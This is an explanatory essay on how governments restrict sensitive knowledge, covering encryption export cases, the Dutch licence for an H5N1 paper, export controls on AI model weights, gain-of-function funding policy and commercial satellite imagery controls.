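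The source code for Snuffle, Bernstein's encryption program, filled less than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until somebody added one. The government still required a licence to publish it, and Bernstein sued in February 1995. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel, of the federal district court in San Francisco, ruled in April 1996 that source code was speech. In December she held that the arms regulations violated the First Amendment as they applied to encryption source code.

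That same month, President Clinton transferred control of non-military encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department, whose export rules cover goods with both civilian and military uses. Exporters had wanted the change for years, but it did little for Bernstein. Publicly available software normally needed no Commerce licence, but encryption code in electronic form did, and posting it on the internet counted as an export unless the author took precautions to keep foreigners out. Printed code still needed no licence, though officials reserved the option of controlling print that a computer could scan.

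Patel struck down the new rules as well on 25 August 1997, but according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, she suspended her order while the government appealed. A Ninth Circuit panel upheld her ruling two to one in May 1999.

The opinion begins with whether Bernstein could challenge the whole licensing system without first applying for a licence. He could if the system gave officials open-ended power over something closely tied to expression. The power was clearly open-ended, since Commerce could refuse any export inconsistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", and the rules gave no further guidance.

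The second depended on what source code is. Bernstein's side offered an example from Harold Abelson, a computer scientist at MIT. The square root of 10 is the number that gives 10 when multiplied by itself, but that definition doesn't include a way to find it. One ancient method is to guess 3, divide 10 by 3 to get 3.333, and average the two to get 3.167. Repeating this with 3.167 gives 3.1623, which is correct to four decimal places. Abelson wrote the method as a short program that another programmer could read as a precise description. Judge Fletcher, writing for the majority, concluded that cryptographers use source code much as mathematicians use equations, and that nobody would doubt that requiring a licence for equations was a prior restraint.

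The government replied that it cared only about what the code did. Unlike a recipe or a blueprint, encryption software can control a computer, and an NSA official had recommended regulating the software "solely on the basis of what it does". Fletcher answered that speech does not lose its protection because it also has a useful function. Fletcher added that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this should not give the government power over what people say.

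The court then asked whether the procedure had enough safeguards. A licensing system for speech has to produce a decision within a short fixed time and allow a prompt appeal to a judge. Commerce had 90 days to decide, but it could refer an application to the President, who had no deadline. The rules also barred applicants from challenging the final decision in court. The majority held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint.

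Judge Nelson dissented. He accepted that academics sometimes use encryption source code to exchange ideas, but thought its main purpose was to build an encryption machine, and that exporting it was therefore closer to conduct than to speech. He was probably right about most encryption code, since people write it to run it, but his argument was weaker for Snuffle, which could not run.

The majority's decision was also narrow. The judges did not hold that all software is speech, and they expressed no view on object code, the strings of 0s and 1s that a computer runs directly. They also did not consider what would happen if publication posed an immediate danger to the country, because the government had not claimed that it did. The ruling lasted less than five months. On 30 September 1999, Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, ordered a rehearing before a larger group of judges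 and withdrew the panel's opinion.

### Junger's website and the rules of 2000

The rehearing never happened. On 14 January 2000, according to EFF's archive of the case, the Commerce Department changed the rules. People could post publicly available encryption source code without waiting for a licence if they notified the government by email. Companies could sell most encryption products abroad, with keys of any length, after a single technical review. The Ninth Circuit sent Bernstein's case back to Patel.

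The change also interrupted Peter Junger's case. Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio and wanted to put encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs needed a licence. It let him export a printed chapter of his textbook that contained encryption code, but an electronic copy of the book would need a licence if it included code that the rules covered. A district judge ruled against Junger because, in the judge's view, what the code did outweighed what it expressed.

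In April 2000 the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, reversed that decision. In *Junger v. Daley*, Chief Judge Martin (2000) compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate, and held that the First Amendment protects source code. He wrote that national security can outweigh free speech, but that the government would have to show that the harm was real and that its rule would reduce it. The evidence did not settle either point, and he returned the case to the lower court to consider the new regulations.

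Bernstein continued the case alone. At a hearing in October 2002, the government's lawyer assured Judge Patel that officials did not want an email every time researchers at a conference changed an algorithm. She relied on such promises and dismissed the case without deciding whether the current rules were constitutional. *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein, 2003) quotes her as saying that he could return if the government made a concrete threat against him.

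After eight years of litigation, programmers could publish encryption code, and the government had kept its power to license. The withdrawn Ninth Circuit opinion set no precedent, and the Sixth Circuit's opinion left the hardest question unanswered. Officials had made concessions before a higher court could rule, which left Bernstein with too little to challenge. In the meantime, the Ninth Circuit judges found evidence that the rules had led some in the field to censor themselves for fear of harming future licence applications.

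### A Dutch licence for a manuscript

The Dutch government faced a similar problem in 2012, over a virus rather than a cipher. Many officials wanted to keep Ron Fouchier's H5N1 methods out of print. They had no law for blocking a scientific paper, but they did have export controls. European Union rules require a licence to export certain materials, or the knowledge needed to make them, from the Union, and Fouchier had submitted his manuscript to *Science*, an American journal.

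In a letter to parliament on 7 March, the health minister, Edith Schippers, wrote that the government required a permit for sending either the virus or detailed information about it outside the EU, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012). The government had already issued one for the World Health Organization's February meeting in Geneva. A Dutch newspaper reported that Henk Bleker, who was responsible for foreign trade, thought refusing a permit could prevent publication of the recipe for the virus.

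The rules exempt basic research, and Fouchier claimed the exemption. He had arguably asked a basic question, which was what allows a bird virus to pass between mammals. But he had also defended the work as a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines against it. Koos van der Bruggen, a political scientist who helped write a Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity, called this position "not so coherent" in The Trench's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*. He also doubted that much purely basic research still existed in the life sciences.

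His second point makes the first less damaging to Fouchier. Almost every medical researcher who applies for a grant promises some practical benefit, so if such promises made the work applied, the exemption would cover hardly any medical research. An official couldn't reliably identify applied work by looking for a usable method in the manuscript either, because basic research also has to describe its methods so that others can check it.

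Fouchier eventually applied for the licence under protest. He could otherwise have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000. Officials met scientists and security experts in The Hague on 23 April, and Bleker granted the licence four days later. According to CIDRAP News' *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012), Bleker said he had weighed freedom of research, health and safety, and had considered the American government's decision to accept publication. Fouchier said a refusal would have been strange after the American decision.

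The Dutch government had gained a few weeks to form its own view, and had got a leading scientist to accept that it could demand a licence. It had not tested whether refusing one would work, and Fouchier had already described his results in Malta.

His employer, Erasmus Medical Center, sued to overturn the requirement. On 20 September 2013 a district court in Haarlem sided with the government, relying partly on UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which is directed against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. On 15 July 2015 the appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that judgment. It held that the lower court should never have taken the case, because Erasmus had applied for a licence and received one.

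Neither side therefore has a ruling on whether the work was basic research or whether the government was entitled to demand a licence. That August, the government told a meeting on the biological weapons treaty that the proceedings had vindicated it. Van der Bruggen thought most people believed the old requirement still applied, and that a scientist who objected would have to sue before applying for a licence. That is a hard choice for anyone who wants to publish soon, since Fouchier's licence took weeks and the lawsuit took years.

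Another gap was that a scientist who published the same method in a Dutch journal would not formally be sending it outside the Union, although readers on other continents could have it within minutes. According to van der Bruggen, neither court addressed this.

### AI model weights

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued its first export controls on the weights of AI models, as part of a larger regulation on advanced chips called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. The controls required a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and a group of close partners. A computer performing a billion billion operations a second would take about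 three years to reach that threshold.

The rule applied only to models whose developers kept the weights private. A company might need a licence to send such weights to one foreign customer, but not to publish them for the whole world. Under the encryption rules of 1996, by contrast, posting code on the internet required permission. Exempting published weights probably spared the department a First Amendment challenge, but it also meant that the rule could not stop a developer from publishing a dangerous model's weights.

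Most of the requirements were due to take effect on 15 May. On 13 May the department, by then under President Trump, announced it would withdraw the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. It argued the rule would have burdened American companies and offended the many countries that did not qualify for the best treatment. The government returned to the subject in June 2026 with an order to a single developer, Anthropic.

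No court had time to consider the 2025 rule, and the encryption cases offer only limited guidance on weights. Bernstein and Junger won because programmers read source code and use it to explain ideas to one another. Researchers do study weights to learn how a model works, but nobody reads billions of them the way programmers read source code. Weights are closer to object code, on which the Ninth Circuit judges declined to express a view.

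## Setting conditions on research money

Export rules apply to anyone who publishes, so officials who enforced them repeatedly faced First Amendment objections. Controlling research through funding is simpler because nobody is entitled to a grant. An agency can refuse one or attach conditions to it, and a scientist who dislikes the conditions can look for money elsewhere.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, makes its biosafety rules a "term and condition of award", according to its summary of proposed changes (NIH, 2026). Institutions that take its money must follow the rules even in work that NIH doesn't fund. A funder can also influence businesses that never apply for a grant. By July 2027, laboratories with federal money must buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow a national screening policy, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*,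 a running list of rule changes. Suppliers that ignore the policy will lose those customers.

### Two proposals in 1980

In 1980 the National Science Foundation was considering research proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of RSA. The foundation let the NSA comment on such proposals, but would not accept an objection without reasons. In July and August Inman wrote to the foundation about the two proposals. According to Wallerstein, the NSA had decided that the probable results would seriously harm national security if the researchers published them. The agency suggested that both men contact it about NSA funding for the work.

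The foundation had faced a similar question before. In 1975 one of its grantees asked whether only the NSA could legally fund cryptography, and the foundation's lawyers found no basis for the idea. In November 1980 its acting director, Donald Langenberg, wrote to *Science* and *Nature* that the foundation would keep supporting the field, coordinate with the NSA, and make sure its grantees reported anything that might need classifying.

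The foundation approved Adleman's grant on 9 December. Under a new duty in the award letter, he had to tell the foundation immediately about any results that might require classification, and let it read them before he published. The foundation could not classify anything itself, so it would pass the material to an agency that could. If the government had not finished its review after 60 days, Adleman could publish. If it classified the results, he had to help officials secure all related notes and papers.

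The arrangement depended on researchers recognising a secret when they found one, and the NSA had already declined to help Hellman do that.

MIT, where Rivest worked, objected to the wording. It thought the clause unnecessary because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. The clause also conflicted with university policy. MIT and the foundation negotiated different wording, and Rivest got his grant on 25 September 1981, more than a year after Inman's letters. The foundation had based its rules on an executive order about information from an agency's employees and contractors. In April 1982 President Reagan signed a new order that also named grantees and let them judge first whether their information was sensitive.

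The NSA had gained a chance to see some results early but had not stopped either project, because another agency with a different mission controlled the money. The NSA then began to compete as a funder. Richard Atkinson, the foundation's director, had suggested in 1978 that the NSA sponsor some unclassified research itself, and it made its first such award in fiscal year 1982.

### Reviewing the experiment before it starts

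The dispute over the flu papers began after the researchers had done the experiments, but a funder can step in earlier. On 29 March 2012, the day the advisory board met to reconsider the papers, the US government issued a policy on overseeing research that others might misuse, according to official statements collected by the National Academies.

In October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for certain *gain-of-function research*, meaning experiments that give an organism new or stronger properties. The pause covered work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more easily spread through the air between mammals. Officials asked researchers already funded for this work to pause it voluntarily, and NIH later let some of the projects continue.

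The government ended the pause in December 2017 and began reviewing proposals one at a time. The funding agency would identify those likely to produce an enhanced version of a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. A group in the Department of Health and Human Services would then weigh the risks and benefits before the agency decided whether to fund them. Klotz and Koblentz, two arms control specialists, thought the principles were reasonable but the review process was too weak.

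The group examined only a handful of projects in its first years, partly because of a narrow definition that focused on pathogens with a high death rate. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported that an advisory board had drafted a proposal to widen the definition. Covid-19 had shown the problem, since it kills a small share of the people it infects but spread easily enough to cause a global disaster.

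The Biden administration replaced the system in May 2024. The new policy required special review for more studies but was narrower than a 2023 proposal, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The new policy also gave more attention to plant and animal diseases and applied the strictest scrutiny to work on extinct pathogens. It covered every federal agency that funded such research, but COGR, an association of research universities, explained that universities were waiting mainly for NIH's instructions because NIH funded most of the research.

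### The grants halted in 2025

On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on what it called dangerous gain-of-function research. Two days later, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) asked grantees to look for such research in their own laboratories and work out how to halt it safely. In June NIH announced that it would end support for such work in countries of concern or without adequate oversight, and suspend the rest.

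Staff at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, the part of NIH that funds most research on pathogens, listed projects that might fall under the order, then removed those they judged harmless. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause. In a statement reprinted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH called the removals inappropriate.

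NIH suspended more than 40 awards, and Memoli flagged another 172 for possible suspension. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for tuberculosis research, counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among those suspended. In July the American Society for Microbiology wrote to NIH's director on behalf of 40 organisations, saying the suspensions had halted research "long recognized as essential to public health" (ASM, 2025).

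Memoli had some reason to pause projects before sorting them, since the order covered potential cases as well as clear ones. But that approach makes sense only if the pause is short. In September 2026 about 40 projects were still waiting, roughly half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is an odd disease to dominate a list meant to prevent pandemics. Some of the other suspended work was on antibodies and had no direct connection with a pathogen.

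### The policy of July 2026

The White House replaced the 2024 policy on 20 July 2026. The new *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research and for life sciences research in countries of concern. The earlier policies had mostly required review of dangerous gain-of-function research.

The definition has two parts. First, the work must involve one of seven outcomes:

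- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms, built from mirror images of life's normal molecules
- weakening immunity or the effect of a vaccine
- making the agent resist treatment or escape detection
- helping it survive or spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a population more susceptible to it
- recreating an agent that has died out or been eradicated

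Second, the result must be capable of causing serious harm to society, including harm to health, farming, trade or the environment. How a proposal is treated then depends on how likely the outcome is.

| Chance of a listed outcome | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Technically possible but highly unlikely | Ordinary rules |
| More than trivial ("potential" dangerous gain-of-function) | Allowed after a special review |
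| Substantial, or the aim of the work | Banned |

The policy sets no numerical thresholds for "trivial" or "substantial", so whether a project gets reviewed or banned could depend on which expert assesses it. The ban doesn't cover purely computational work, including the design of new agents, unless the work involves a foreign entity of concern.

Officials gave themselves 90 days to create a single government-wide review board. The policy allows 120 days for detailed guidance in one passage and 180 days in another. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the 120-day deadline, which fell on 17 November. The agency is keeping the flagged projects on hold until both the guidance and the board are in place. In mid-November, Harvard Medical School was still advising its researchers to watch for the guidance.

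### One grant, stage by stage

Suppose a virologist at an American university wants NIH money to study whether a virus of farm animals could adapt to people. The application would go through these stages:

1. The virologist makes the first decision. Before applying, she must state in writing whether the work is dangerous gain-of-function research, potentially so, or neither. She sees a real chance that the virus will gain a new host, so she declares it as potential.
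2. A university committee of at least five experts, none with a conflict of interest, works with her on an initial comparison of risks and benefits. A designated university official certifies, under penalty of law, that the application is accurate.
3. NIH decides whether the proposal is worth considering for funding, and checks how she classified it. If it finds that the work meets the full definition, it cannot pay. Otherwise it asks the virologist and the committee for a complete risk assessment and a plan to keep the project out of the banned category.
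4. The government-wide board reviews these documents and makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days. It can suggest changes to the experiments.
5. NIH makes the final decision. If it awards the grant, it writes the safety plan into the terms.
6. The university committee checks at least once a year that she is following the plan, and NIH must approve any changes to it. If she gets a result that may fall under the ban, she must stop at once and notify the university and NIH within 24 hours.
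7. When she publishes, she must respect any limits on sharing information that she accepted with the grant. Journals may choose to review the paper more strictly, but there is no general rule that officials must approve it.

For now, the application would stall before the fourth stage, because NIH is not yet processing proposals of this kind.

A researcher who answers "neither" at the first stage avoids most of this. NIH checks the answers on proposals it is considering, and the board may audit up to a quarter of the "neither" answers each year. A researcher or university can lose current federal funding and up to five years of future life sciences funding over a false answer. Agencies must also make compliance a condition that matters for payment under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government, so a university that knowingly certifies something untrue could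 also face a fraud case.

### Too broad, too narrow or too secret

Microbiologists mostly complain that the rules cover too much. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology warned that shutting down such broadly defined research would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, wanted the government to spend money on safer facilities and training instead. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, told the journal *Science* that she thought the policy was meant to have a chilling effect, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

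Researchers also fear losing early warning of new diseases. In October 2026 NIH revived a network for studying emerging infections but barred it from searching for new viruses in wildlife, according to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026). Scientists objected that the search was part of the network's purpose. This condition was separate from the July policy and restricted a different activity, since finding a virus in a bat does not make it more dangerous. There is still a safety argument for the restriction, because people who collect samples can catch a virus or bring it back to a laboratory, but it also leaves health agencies knowing less about what is circulating.

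Biosecurity critics had complained for years that the rules were too weak. Experts cited by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health described the restrictions before the 2024 policy as "insufficient to ensure safety and security". Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had pressed for tighter rules since the flu experiments, gave the 2024 policy an A minus (Zimmer and Mueller 2024), but regretted that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects. The 2026 board must name its members and publish an annual report on its recommendations, which should help, though it can withhold sensitive details. The government describes the board as an independent third party, but federal agencies will set it up and officials will sit on it alongside outside experts.

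Lipsitch was less sure about the 2026 policy and thought officials could apply it too loosely or too strictly. The health department defends it in ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) as "a single, clear standard" that replaces several subjective ones. That is hard to accept when so much depends on whether a chance is trivial or substantial. By the policy's own definition, the safety plan is not a way to allow potential dangerous gain-of-function research, even though only such research needs one.

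Critics who called the scope of the 2017 rules too narrow were right, because the rules could miss a contagious virus with a low death rate. A definition based on outcomes can cover a pathogen that nobody thought to list, but it gives much more discretion to whoever applies it. The tuberculosis grants are the best evidence that officials can use that discretion badly.

### When someone else pays

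All these duties come with federal money, so they weaken as the connection with that money weakens.

| Who pays, and where | What the 2026 policy requires |
|---|---|
| Federal agency, at a university | Review of potential cases; ban on dangerous ones |
| Private foundation, at a university with other federal life sciences grants | University must identify such work and report it to its main federal funder every year |
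| Company, in its own laboratory with no federal money | Nothing; officials "strongly" encourage equivalent checks |

In the second case, the policy encourages the university to prevent dangerous work but doesn't forbid the experiment. The report gives officials a chance to notice and object. In the third case, officials may never hear of the experiment. Officials warn that a laboratory without equivalent checks may find it harder to get federal grants or contracts later, but that matters little to a company that wants neither.

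The officials who wrote the policy acknowledged this gap. They noted that stopping all such research in the United States would take further legislation, and left the question of private funding to a working group. As of late 2026, privately funded laboratories therefore remain outside the ban. They are still subject to other laws, including export rules and controls on possessing certain dangerous pathogens, but neither of these provides a general review of planned experiments.

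The NSA had foreseen a similar problem in cryptography. By 1982 it expected growing commercial interest to bring more researchers into the field, which increased the chance that someone would publish the breakthrough it feared. A clause in a National Science Foundation grant would not bind researchers whose employers paid for their work.

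## Licensing private operators and buying what they produce

American law requires a licence from the Commerce Department to operate a private imaging satellite, so officials can set terms before the satellite takes its first picture, even if the company wants no federal grant. Licensing suits satellites better than it would have suited ciphers, because few companies can afford a satellite and nobody can launch one in secret. But foreign operators also sell satellite pictures, and an American licence doesn't bind them.

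### Why Washington let companies in

The US government first tried to commercialize its own civilian satellites. In 1984 Congress cleared the way for a private company, EOSAT, to run Landsat and sell the images, according to Rowberg's report for Congress, *Commercial Remote Sensing by Satellite* (2002). Too few customers wanted the images, and demand fell further after EOSAT raised its prices. Landsat's best resolution was then 30 metres, against 10 for France's SPOT, and by 1989 SPOT was outselling it, according to Ann Florini and Yahya Dehqanzada's essay *Commercial Satellite Imagery Comes of Age* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 1999).

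Civilian satellites had meanwhile shown how much they could reveal about a secretive government. After a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in April 1986, a Landsat satellite detected a plume of warm water in a lake at the site. News organisations also used satellite pictures to report on the accident, though they got the number of burning reactors wrong. During the Gulf War the Pentagon spent $5 million to $6 million on Landsat images. In 1992 Congress passed the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act, which returned Landsat to government control and set out how private companies could get licences for their own satellites.

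The Act left companies unsure what conditions they would face. President Clinton's directive of March 1994 was meant to settle that, and it loosened the limits on selling high-resolution images to foreigners. The administration feared that France, Russia and India would otherwise dominate the market, and it worried about American aerospace firms after the Cold War. By 1999 a joint venture with a Russian firm, Sovinformsputnik, was selling images with a resolution of 1.5 metres. If Washington had kept American companies out of the market, customers could have bought from sellers it did not control.

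WorldView Inc. received the first licence in 1993. By the autumn of 1999, 12 more American companies had one, and investors had put an estimated $1.2 billion into the industry.

### What a licence asks of a company

Sleeth (2004), in *Commercial Imagery Satellite Threat*, a paper by an Air Force major at the Naval War College, lists the conditions that the government attached to licences. Together with those that Rowberg takes from the 1992 Act, they required a company to:

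- keep a record of what it had told the satellite to photograph over the past year, and show it to officials
- use only encryption and transmission formats that the government had approved
- tell the government about its agreements with foreigners
- offer raw images at a reasonable price to the government of any country it photographed
- accept limits on what it collected or sold when national security required them

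Companies also had to wait 24 hours before releasing a new picture. The duty to sell to the countries in the pictures matches principles the UN General Assembly adopted in 1986. The Soviet bloc and many developing countries had wanted a right to approve images of their territory in advance, while the United States had long argued for unrestricted photography from space, partly to protect its spy satellites. The principles gave countries only a right to buy copies of images of their territory.

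Officials could also limit how much detail a satellite recorded. In 2002, American companies could not sell radar images with a resolution finer than 5 metres, while Canada was planning a radar satellite with 3-metre resolution.

Sometimes the government paid for sharper images and kept most of them for itself. The Air Force agreed to pay the company OrbImage up to $30 million for a sensor that would record many narrow bands of colour, which helps analysts tell one material from another. Government agencies would get most of the 8-metre images, and OrbImage could sell the public a 24-metre version, in which each pixel covered nine times as much ground. The satellite that was to carry the sensor failed to reach orbit in September 2001.

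### How shutter control works

*Shutter control* is the government's power to temporarily stop a licensed company from collecting or selling images of an area. Florini and Dehqanzada quote the clause that put this power into each licence. The Secretary of Defense decides when national security may be at risk, and the Secretary of State decides when international obligations or foreign policy may be. The Secretary of Commerce can then order the company to limit collection, distribution, or both, "to the extent necessitated by the given situation".

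Suppose a general wants to assemble special forces at an airfield without the enemy finding out. Going by Sleeth's description, the request would pass through these steps:

1. The general asks the Secretary of Defense for shutter control while still planning the operation. The request has to explain which vital interests are at stake and how much control is needed. Holding back pictures of the airfield for a few days might be enough.
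2. Officials check the request with the intelligence agencies, which use commercial pictures themselves.
3. If the Secretary of Defense agrees, the Secretary of Commerce gives the order and the company stops taking the pictures, or takes them and holds them back.

Sleeth thought this could take too long in an unexpected crisis. Deciding how large an area to block is also hard, since troops depend on bases and supply routes well outside the battlefield. And a blocked area attracts attention, much as Flerov noticed the missing physics papers in 1942.

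The press objected to shutter control altogether. The Radio-Television News Directors Association argued that it let the government impose prior restraint without proving a clear and present danger, and promised to sue the first time the government used it. Some critics thought the government should have to show that a restriction would save lives. Others said "foreign policy" was too vague a reason to withhold images from the public. Supporters answered that national security was reason enough, even if officials could not specify the danger in advance.

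The critics had a good case, since the Ninth Circuit panel in Bernstein's lawsuit had objected to very similar wording in the encryption rules. But a satellite company accepts the condition when it takes the licence, and Bernstein had agreed to no such condition. An order not to photograph an airfield is also easier to defend than an order not to publish an existing picture. No court had settled the matter by January 2002, because the government had never invoked the power.

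### The limit on pictures of Israel

The Kyl–Bingaman Amendment placed a standing ban on American companies collecting or selling images of Israel more detailed than those routinely available from other commercial sources. The President could extend the ban to other places. Florini and Dehqanzada reported persistent allegations that Israel wanted to protect its own satellite business as much as its security. An Israeli venture entered the market in December 2000 with a satellite that had a resolution of 1.8 metres.

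Because the law tied the limit to what other sellers offered, officials could relax it as foreign satellites improved. In 2020 the Commerce Department set it at 40 centimetres after finding that comparable foreign images were "readily and consistently available", according to New Space Economy, a website about the space business. Images at that resolution show the general shape of a car, but American companies were still not allowed to match the slightly sharper 30-centimetre images that Airbus, the European aerospace company, sells.

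### Buying the pictures of Afghanistan

The United States began bombing Afghanistan in October 2001. Anyone willing to pay could have bought IKONOS satellite pictures of the results, and many people expected the government to use shutter control for the first time. Instead, the Pentagon's National Imagery and Mapping Agency bought exclusive rights to every IKONOS picture of the war zone. Aviation Week's *Shutter Control* gives the price as $1,912,500 a month.

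The agency signed for 30 days and extended the contract for another 30 in November, for a total of about $3.8 million. According to Flight International, a single picture could cost up to $3,000, so a month's fee would have bought about 640 pictures at that price. The agency had been spending about $5 million a year on commercial images of the whole world. Sleeth called the purchase very expensive, but the fee was less than half of one per cent of the $1 billion the Pentagon was seeking from Congress for commercial images after the attacks of 11 September.

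The IKONOS pictures had some military use, such as helping the Pentagon assess bomb damage. American spy satellites had a resolution close to 10 centimetres, about eight times finer than that of IKONOS, but there were too few of them to cover everything. The Pentagon did not need exclusive rights to the IKONOS pictures, though, because it could have bought them and let others buy them too.

The purchase was legally safer than shutter control, under which the government would have ordered the company not to sell pictures. News organisations had already promised to challenge such an order in court. Under the contract, the company chose to sell everything to one customer, and newspapers have no general right to make a company sell them pictures. Space Imaging's Washington representative, Mark Brender, called the deal "a solid business transaction". It also preserved the company's income, which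 mattered to a government trying to build up the industry, since no commercial satellite company was making a profit at the time.

*Nieman Reports*, a journalism magazine, collected the objections. Reporters Without Borders called the contract disguised censorship. Ernest Miller, writing in a Yale law newsletter, argued that it was shutter control by means the regulations didn't provide for. The contract needed only a budget, so it avoided the regulations' requirement that senior officials decide there was a danger. In *The Guardian*, Duncan Campbell reported that the Pentagon seemed to have decided on the purchase on 10 October and backdated it. News organisations had just tried to buy pictures of Daruta, where bombing had reportedly killed many civilians. The Pentagon said the raids had hit training camps nearby.

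Miller's point is the strongest of these. The contract let the mapping agency decide which pictures the public could see, and by the time of the *Nieman Reports* article Space Imaging had released only one before-and-after pair from Afghanistan, showing a precise strike on an airfield near Kandahar that had left nearby homes undamaged. An IKONOS picture taken before the contract was less flattering to the Pentagon, which had released video of what looked like a successful attack on military jets at Kabul airport. In the picture, taken 18 months earlier, Tim Brown, an analyst at GlobalSecurity.org, found the same aircraft in exactly the same places and concluded that they were derelict cargo planes.

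### Who else could see Afghanistan

The purchase worked as well as it did because buyers had few alternatives. France forbade Spot Image, the company that ran SPOT, to sell pictures of Afghanistan to anyone but the French government. Spot Image had also restricted sales after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, when it stopped selling to Iraq and refused to sell television companies pictures of the region unless another supplier provided them first. Russia had no imaging satellites in orbit after its only working photographic spy satellite returned its main capsule to Earth on 10 October 2001. ImageSat, an Israeli-backed company, still sold pictures, but only about two weeks after taking them.

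The French ban probably mattered less than the IKONOS contract, because SPOT's pictures were too coarse to show individual aircraft. Going by the figures in Sleeth's paper, IKONOS pictures were sharp enough to identify an aircraft's type.

Even so, the contract left an obvious gap, because it did not cover bases in other countries that supported the war. Sleeth had served in an Air Force squadron that plays the enemy in exercises. While the Pentagon was paying to keep pictures of Afghanistan off the market, the squadron bought IKONOS pictures of two of these bases, Karshi-Khanabad in Uzbekistan and Al Udeid in the Gulf. It made such purchases through a third party with a personal credit card. Meanwhile, aid agencies could not get pictures of Afghanistan to plan their work.

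Buying everything also becomes harder as the number of sellers grows. A second American company, DigitalGlobe, launched QuickBird, a satellite with a resolution of 61 centimetres, in October 2001. A government that wanted to buy all the imagery again would soon have to pay several companies, some of them foreign and under contract to other customers.

### The tiers of 2020

The US Commerce Department's 2020 licensing rule sorts private satellite systems into tiers, partly according to whether foreigners already offer comparable capabilities. If they do, strict conditions would take business from American companies without keeping the pictures from anyone, so the government has little reason to impose them. If a system can do something no foreign system can, the government may keep more power over it.

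An American company that sells 30-centimetre daylight satellite images competes directly with Airbus. A radar satellite, which can take images at night and through cloud, might face tighter licence terms if its images were sharper than any sold abroad.

Canada's own law, which took effect in 2007, was written with one capable radar satellite in mind. An independent review in 2022 questioned how many of the older controls were worth keeping now that many countries had commercial satellites.

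The American test makes sense for deciding whether to license a satellite, but it is a weaker guide to what a buyer can get during a war. Officials who treat a foreign capability as available are assuming that its owner will keep selling. SPOT was in orbit in October 2001, but France had stopped sales of the relevant images.

### Ukraine loses access in 2025

By the 2020s the US government was buying so many commercial satellite images that it could restrict access by changing who was allowed to use them. In 2022 the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, awarded contracts to BlackSky, Maxar and Planet, and called them its largest commercial imagery effort ever. One way the government shares the images it buys is through an online service called Global Enhanced GEOINT Delivery.

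Ukraine used the service during its war with Russia. According to New Space Economy, Reuters reported in March 2025 that the US government had temporarily suspended Ukraine's access. The government did not need shutter control to do this, because it only stopped sharing images through a channel it controlled. The satellites kept working, and the companies could still sell to other customers.

The suspension raised few of the constitutional problems of 2001, since a government that has bought something can usually choose whom to share it with. It was still serious for Ukraine, which had come to rely on a service that another country could switch off.

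### Pictures of the Iran war

In 2007, Thompson's *A Political History of U.S. Commercial Remote Sensing, 1984-2007* described a scenario that supporters of strict controls dreaded. Iran could buy a high-resolution commercial satellite image of an American base in Qatar, identify the command buildings and hit them with missiles. In 2026, the United States and Israel were at war with Iran, and American officials suspected that Iran was using commercial satellite images to choose targets.

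Planet Labs, a Californian company with a large fleet of small satellites, restricted its pictures in stages.

| Date in 2026 | Planet's policy |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Holds new pictures of the Gulf states for 96 hours |
| Later in March | Lengthens the delay to 14 days |
| 4 April | Withholds pictures of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone indefinitely, including those taken since 9 March |
| Early July | Reopens access to about 250,000 pictures taken since 9 March |
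| November | Has restored access only in part |

*US Satellite Firm Blacks Out Iran War Images Per US Government Request*, published on Antiwar.com, reports the first delay. Planet said the delay was meant to stop opponents from using fresh pictures against American allies. Under the April policy, Planet would release pictures case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest. The July figure comes from Кенер (2026), *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране*, a Russian-language report on an Israeli news site. The report said the reopened pictures documented damage to almost 800 military sites in Iran.

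Planet told customers about the April restriction in an email, quoted in Free Press Journal's *Eyes in the Sky Go Dark*, which said the US government had "requested all satellite imagery providers voluntarily implement an indefinite withhold". By Planet's account, then, it was complying with a request rather than with shutter control, which is an order that licensed companies must follow.

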